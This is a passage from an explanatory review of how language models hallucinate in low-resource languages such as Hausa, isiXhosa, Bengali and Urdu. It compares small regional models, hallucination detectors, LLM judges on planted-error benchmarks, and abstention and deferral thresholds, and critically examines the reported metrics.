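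The cause seems to be interference between similar names. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model facts about invented places with realistic names, it started making mistakes about real cities. Teaching it even a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. The damage was milder with ordinary instruction data, where accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started.

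Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments in a low-resource language, and the result could differ. A model may know a fact in English but never give it when asked in Hausa, so the test would class the fact as unknown. Fine-tuning on that fact in Hausa might cause few new errors, because it agrees with what the model already knows, or it might cause as many as fine-tuning on a new fact. Researchers could test this by sorting facts into those the model knows in both languages, only in English, or in neither, fine-tuning on each group in Hausa, and counting the new errors in both languages.

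### Small models for one region

A developer can train a small model from scratch instead of adapting a large one. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) did this for South Africa's 11 official written languages. MzansiLM has only 125 million parameters and was trained on 3.8 billion tokens, 84% of them Afrikaans or English. A more balanced mixture of languages gave worse results.

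| isiXhosa | MzansiLM, tuned for the task | MzansiLM, general instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | AfroXLMR-large, tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (macro F1) | 78.5 | 50.9 | 68.4 | 97.3 |
| Finding names (macro F1) | 48.4 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 89.9 |
| Intent (accuracy, %) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 34.3 | 96.9 |

After training for a single task, MzansiLM beat Llama, a model more than 500 times its size, on two of the three tasks. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Llama had no such training and may have lost points for how it formatted its lists of names. On turning structured data into isiXhosa sentences, MzansiLM scored 20.65 BLEU after training on fewer than 4,000 examples, while the 13-billion-parameter Aya model scored 8.9. With general instruction tuning, MzansiLM scored zero on that task, and without any tuning it produced nothing usable on the naming task.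 A model this small can learn a single task from examples, but general instruction tuning doesn't make it a working assistant.

Lombard and colleagues attribute the intent scores to the task being difficult for text-generating models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Size alone can't explain the scores, since AfriBERTa, a classifier with 126 million parameters, got 94.4% right. MzansiLM scored below chance, probably because many of its replies weren't valid labels.

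InkubaLM, a 400-million-parameter model trained on text in five African languages, has similar limits. In tests by Buzaaba and colleagues, it averaged 24.8% on AfriMMLU and 33.7% on natural language inference, about what guessing would give.

Adapting a larger model works better for general use. After continued pretraining, Qwen 3 14B averaged 63.6 in the 20 African languages, ahead of the unadapted Gemma 3 27B at 60.7. In the Basque study, the extra text helped most on questions about the Basque Country. The adapted 8B Llama got 65% of these right and the unadapted 70B version 54%, although the larger model was well ahead on questions about the rest of the world. The adapted 70B model reached 78% on the local questions, between GPT-4o at 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80%.

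## Detecting invented content and declining to answer

Prompting and further training don't fully stop a model from inventing things, so developers also try to catch bad answers before a user relies on them. A detector scores how suspect each answer is. A program can then hide the most suspect answers or send them to a person to check, but this helps Urdu speakers only if the detector works in Urdu.

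### How the detectors work

One kind of detector reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Datta and colleagues, who asked about capitals, countries and official languages in five languages, built one in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a program saves the activations of its last layer at the first token of the answer.
2. The program compares the answer with the reference and labels it correct or hallucinated.
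3. A small neural network learns from 80% of the answers to predict the label from the activations.
4. The network scores the other 20%, which it has not seen before.

This takes about 2,000 labelled answers for each kind of question, and access to the model's internal workings, which companies seldom give.

Other detectors ask the same question many times and check whether the answers agree. A model that knows the capital of a county should name the same town each time, while one that is guessing will often name several. Datta and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and measured agreement in two ways. SelfCheckGPT, in the version they used, estimates from the samples how probable each word of the model's main answer is:

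score = 1 − e^(−average negative log-probability of the words)

The exponential term is the typical probability of a word (a geometric mean). If it is 0.9, the samples mostly repeat the answer and the score is 0.1. If it is 0.2, the score is 0.8 and the answer is suspect. The method compares words, so two Bengali spellings of the same town's name count as disagreement.

Semantic entropy tries to avoid this by grouping the answers by meaning. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar lists go into one group. If p is a group's share of the total probability, then:

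entropy = −sum of (p × log p) over all groups

If all 20 answers are equally probable, the entropy is 0.33 when 18 name Mertzon and two name Albemarle, and 1.61 when they split evenly among five towns. Neither SelfCheckGPT nor semantic entropy can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

The remaining approach is to ask another language model, the judge, whether the answer contains a hallucination. A judge needs no training data and can check any model's output, but it has to understand the answer's language.

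### Do detectors fail as much as the models do?

| Average AUROC for four models | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, activations | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Capitals, SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Capitals, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Countries, activations | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
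| Humanities, activations | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | not covered |
| Humanities, SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | not covered |

The activation detector performs best throughout, though it is the only one of the three trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question.

On country questions, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the activation detector's AUROC was only 2% lower. Datta and colleagues summarise such comparisons with TPHR, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the accuracy gap to the AUROC gap, so a value of 1 means the accuracy gap is ten times the AUROC gap.

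TPHR is unstable when the AUROC gap is small. For Mistral 24B on capitals, accuracy is 51 points lower in Bengali than in English and AUROC is one point higher, which gives a TPHR of 1.71. But AUROC typically varied by about two points when the researchers retrained the detector on different random splits of the data. A three-point gap would have given a TPHR of 1.23.

Percentages also make the detector's losses look too small, because a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. The comparison is fairer if the score for guessing is subtracted from both AUROC and multiple-choice accuracy before the percentages are calculated.

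| Share of the English lead over guessing lost in Bengali (%) | Models' accuracy | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64 | 17 |
| Countries | 64 | 6 |
| Official languages | 62 | 3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 53 | 47 |
| Humanities, multiple choice | 59 | 59 |

On the open questions, the detector's performance drops much less than the models' does. On multiple choice, it drops about as much, and for Mistral 7B in Bengali the detector scores 0.51 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

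Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors still work well across languages because their task is simpler. A model writing Urdu chooses among many unfamiliar tokens, while a detector chooses between two labels in any language. As evidence, they show that the entropy of the detector's predictions hardly changes between languages. For Mistral 24B on countries, it is 0.30 in English and 0.34 in Urdu.

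However, low entropy only means a detector is confident. For Mistral 7B on countries, the detector's entropy is lowest in Hindi (0.07, compared with 0.33 in English), and so is its AUROC (0.66, compared with 0.79). That model got 93% of the Hindi questions wrong, so a detector could be confident by labelling nearly every answer hallucinated. The explanation doesn't fit the multiple-choice results either, since the detector has the same two labels there and still loses about half its lead.

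The activation detector may also be learning which answers are usually right, though the study did not test this. The country questions all have the same form, and the first token often reveals the answer. A detector might learn that "India" tends to be correct without detecting any uncertainty. Sampling methods can't learn this shortcut because they aren't trained. On capitals, SelfCheckGPT lost about a third of its lead over guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and semantic entropy lost about half. Some signal of uncertainty therefore remains in these languages, but probably less than the best activation results suggest.

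### Detectors trained only on English

Labelled answers are scarce in low-resource languages, but a detector trained on English may not work well in them. Datta and colleagues tested English-trained detectors in other languages. For the version that reads the model's attention layer, average AUROC on the open questions was 20–38% lower in the other languages than in English. On questions about capitals, it fell from 0.80 in English to 0.54 in Hindi, 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, barely better than guessing.

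Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss. On capitals, the pooled detector scored 0.67 to 0.72 outside English, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for detectors trained on each language separately.

The researchers explain the failure with a simplified example in which one number summarises the activations. In English, the number is around −5 for hallucinated answers and 5 for correct ones, while in Urdu it is around 10 for hallucinated answers and −10 for correct ones. The two kinds of answer are easy to separate in either language, but a detector trained on English would label the Urdu answers the wrong way round. Something like this may have happened with Mistral 7B, whose English-trained detector scored 0.41 on Urdu capitals, so it tended to rank correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones.

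Whether a hallucination detector transfers between languages may depend on the model. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports that detectors can transfer between English and Arabic for some of six models, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. Arabic has far more text than Urdu, so this is limited evidence for lower-resource languages.

### Planted errors in South African government text

Judges are easiest to test on planted errors, because the right verdict is known in advance. For *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) took statements from South African government web pages available in English and in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make the same single change in both versions, to a time, a name, a number or a place. In one example, the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance changed from six months to two years. Pairs of speakers checked 500 items in each language,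 and both speakers approved 90% of them.

Four open models then judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false, without worked examples.

| F1 for finding false statements | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
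| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| Calling every statement false | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The last row follows from the make-up of the test. Llama scores below it in all four South African languages, and T0++ does in three. Both models are still of some use, because F1 penalises a judge that flags too little, and Llama's accuracy over the five languages was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. But an F1 of 55 does not show that a model catches about half of the errors with few mistakes.

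In Sepedi, the models missed 21.7% of the errors they had caught in English, but flagged only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Ralethe and Buys see this as a bias towards greater scepticism of English. It could also mean that models tend to accept Sepedi sentences they can't follow.

Changed numbers were the easiest to spot. Gemma's F1 for them averaged 83 in the South African languages and 89 in English, compared with 68 and 84 for changed names. Unlike the name of a government department, a figure such as 3.5% looks the same in every language.

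The judges were given only the statement, so the task also required knowledge of South African rules. When Ralethe and Buys supplied up to five related facts, Gemma's score rose from 71.3 to 85.5 in Sepedi and from 86.4 to 91.4 in English. They report that the added facts shrank the gap with English by 59.4% on average, but their F1 scores imply a reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. They treat the result as an upper limit because an ordinary search would often miss the right facts.

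### Planted errors in Bengali

*BenHalluEval* (Adib, Sani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven models can detect false content in Bengali. GPT-5.4 wrote 12,000 false items, which were answers to questions about a passage, summaries of health queries, and solutions to maths problems with one faulty step. The test also includes correct items from existing Bengali datasets. These are needed because a model could otherwise catch every error by flagging everything. The models could see the passage, query or problem when they judged each item.

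| Correct items flagged / false items missed (%) | Questions | Questions in mixed Bengali and English | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14 / 17 | 24 / 20 | 8 / 11 | 32 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 48 / 29 | 40 / 14 | 18 / 7 | 20 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28 / 66 | 17 / 31 | 5 / 11 | 25 / 29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16 / 79 | 20 / 38 | 4 / 31 | 6 / 73 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 88 / 20 | 86 / 25 | 71 / 10 | 2 / 97 |
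| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 / 82 | 14 / 78 | 32 / 26 | 17 / 89 |
| TigerLLM 9B (Bengali) | 18 / 38 | 26 / 37 | 5 / 48 | 21 / 86 |

If the two figures in a cell add up to 100, the judge is no better than one that always gives the same verdict. Llama comes close to this on questions, flagging 18% of the false answers and 14% of the correct ones. Mistral flags nearly every answer to a question and passes nearly every maths solution. Giving nearly every item the same verdict is another case of label collapse, with "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated" as the labels. If Mistral were tested only on false items, it would look like one of the best judges of questions and the worst judge of maths.

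Some of the misses on questions may be reasonable. The answers counted as false include true statements that don't answer the question, such as "Bangladesh is a South Asian country" when the question is about its capital. Others are vague. A judge that takes "hallucinated" to mean "untrue" would accept both kinds.

Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek missed far fewer false answers when the questions mixed Bengali and English in Latin letters. Adib and colleagues suggest that Latin script moves these models closer to what they learned from English. The way the test was built may be a simpler explanation, because GPT-5.4 wrote the false answers in Latin letters while the correct answers stayed in Bengali script. The script alone therefore separated correct answers from false ones, and a judge might have flagged an answer because it looked unlike the Bengali passage.

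They also argue that training on Bengali matters more than model size, because TigerLLM came second on the ordinary questions. But it had the highest combined error rate of any model on maths, and one specialised model is weak evidence for the claim.

#### Asking the judge to reason first

Adib and colleagues asked Mistral and Llama to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and mostly this moved the errors around. On questions, Llama's misses fell from 78% to 13%, but its false alarms rose from 14% to 83%. (The starting figures match the mixed-language test, so it is unclear which questions this covers, though Llama began at nearly the same point on both.)

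Mistral's summaries are the exception, since false alarms fell from 71% to 45% while misses rose only from 10% to 14%. Adib and colleagues instead single out the maths result for Llama as the one substantive gain, but Llama's average error fell only from 53.3% to 52.2%, which is still higher than it would get by giving the same verdict every time.

### Why planted errors may mislead

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. They often contradict a text that the judge can see, and one model writes all of them, so they may share a recognisable style. A shared style may have helped the activation detector in *MultiHaluDet*. In one of its two datasets, the correct answers come from an answer key and the false ones from a small Gemma model, so a detector could get part of its score by telling the model's phrasing from the answer key's.

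Artificial errors can also be harder to detect than real ones. A judge can easily miss one altered digit in an otherwise accurate sentence, whereas real errors, as Ralethe and Buys point out, often occur together. Some designers make artificial errors harder to detect on purpose. For *PerHalluEval*, a Persian benchmark, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues used token probabilities to select the most believable false answers.

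Natural and planted errors probably differ most in how likely the judge model is to make the same mistake. A natural error often comes from a gap or confusion that other models share, since they are trained on much the same web pages. If the judge would also give Albemarle as the capital of Irion County, it will accept the answer. Planted errors have no such link to the judge's own mistakes. Checking whether samples agree doesn't help detect planted errors, because the model being tested never produced them. Scores on planted errors are therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting how many real errors a judge will catch.

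### How far judges agree with people

Researchers often use language models as judges for languages where human experts are hardest to find, but these judges are also least reliable there. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Most of the papers relied on a single judge, and the review warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

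The review reports agreement between judges and people as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Kappa was 0.49 when the judge chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when it scored a single answer. Agreement was weakest in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. Judges were also inconsistent across languages, with a kappa of about 0.3. Checking for hallucination usually means scoring a single answer, so 0.31 is the more relevant figure for agreement with people.

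A second judge can at least reveal a problem, as it did with the Bangla summaries, where using GPT-5.2 alone would have given an estimated hallucination rate of zero.

### Teaching a model to decline

A model can also assess its own answer and decline to give it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) found that existing ways of deciding when to abstain worked less well in low-resource languages. In its method, the model proposes an answer, comments on it in several related languages, and uses the comments to decide whether to abstain. The languages could be related by grammar, geography or culture.

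In tests that included eight high-resource and seven low-resource languages, this raised abstain accuracy in the low-resource languages by up to 9.2%. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when it would have answered wrongly. It has to be read alongside the number of questions answered, since a model that is wrong 90% of the time would score 90% by declining every question.

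### Where to set the threshold

Most systems decline to answer when their confidence in an answer falls below a threshold. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions in English, getting 80 right, and 100 in Hausa, getting 50 right.

| Threshold | English: answers shown | English: correct | Hausa: answers shown | Hausa: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
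| 0.6 | 85 | 75 (88%) | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| 0.8 | 60 | 57 (95%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 in English removes seven of the ten wrong answers that users would have seen, but also withholds 18 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about medicine doses but a nuisance for homework questions.

With a threshold of 0.6 in both languages, Hausa speakers get fewer answers than English speakers, and a larger share of those answers are wrong. Raising the Hausa threshold to 0.8 would bring accuracy up to the 80% that English speakers get with no threshold, but would leave four in five Hausa questions unanswered. Separate thresholds let a developer choose between more wrong answers and more unanswered questions, but Hausa speakers are still at a disadvantage either way. Choosing a Hausa threshold sensibly also requires Hausa answers that people have marked as right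 or wrong.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers within one language across all thresholds, so a good AUROC does not show that scores are comparable between languages. A detector could have the same AUROC in English and Hausa even if answers scoring 0.6 have a 90% chance of being right in one language and a 60% chance in the other.

### Passing doubtful cases to a doctor

Ali and colleagues tested such a rule on their orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi, using their trained classifier rather than a chatbot. The system accepts a label only if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.60, the note mentions symptoms or body parts that support the label, and the writing is in the expected script without too much mixing. It sends every other note to a person.

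| 5,000 notes | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the system accepts everything (%) | 73.2 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
| Notes accepted under the rule (%) | 75 | 72 | 70 |
| Accuracy among accepted notes (%) | 85.4 | 84.6 | 83.2 |

The rule cut the number of wrong labels accepted from about 1,425 to 564, but it sent about 1,385 notes to review, about 524 of which already had the right label. A policy based on confidence alone accepted slightly more notes (75%, compared with 72.3% for the rule) but was less accurate on them (80.2%, compared with 84.4%), so the checks on symptoms and script seem to help.

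Punjabi does worst in every row, as in the Hausa example, but by a much smaller margin. One likely reason is that the classifier's confidence is less reliable in Punjabi. On the full test set, its confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 10 points on average in Punjabi, compared with 5 in English.

The overall accuracy of 71.5% before deferral is hard to explain, because Ali and colleagues say they drew the 5,000 notes at random from a test set on which the same classifier averaged 87.9%. Chance could account for a difference of about one point, but not 16. The notes were probably harder than usual or were processed differently, so the benefit of deferral could be smaller on ordinary notes.

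No doctor took part in the trial. Ali and colleagues estimate that review could correct about 603 errors, but they assume that reviewers would fix 70% of the wrong labels they see. A clinic would also need someone who reads Punjabi and has time to check three in ten notes.
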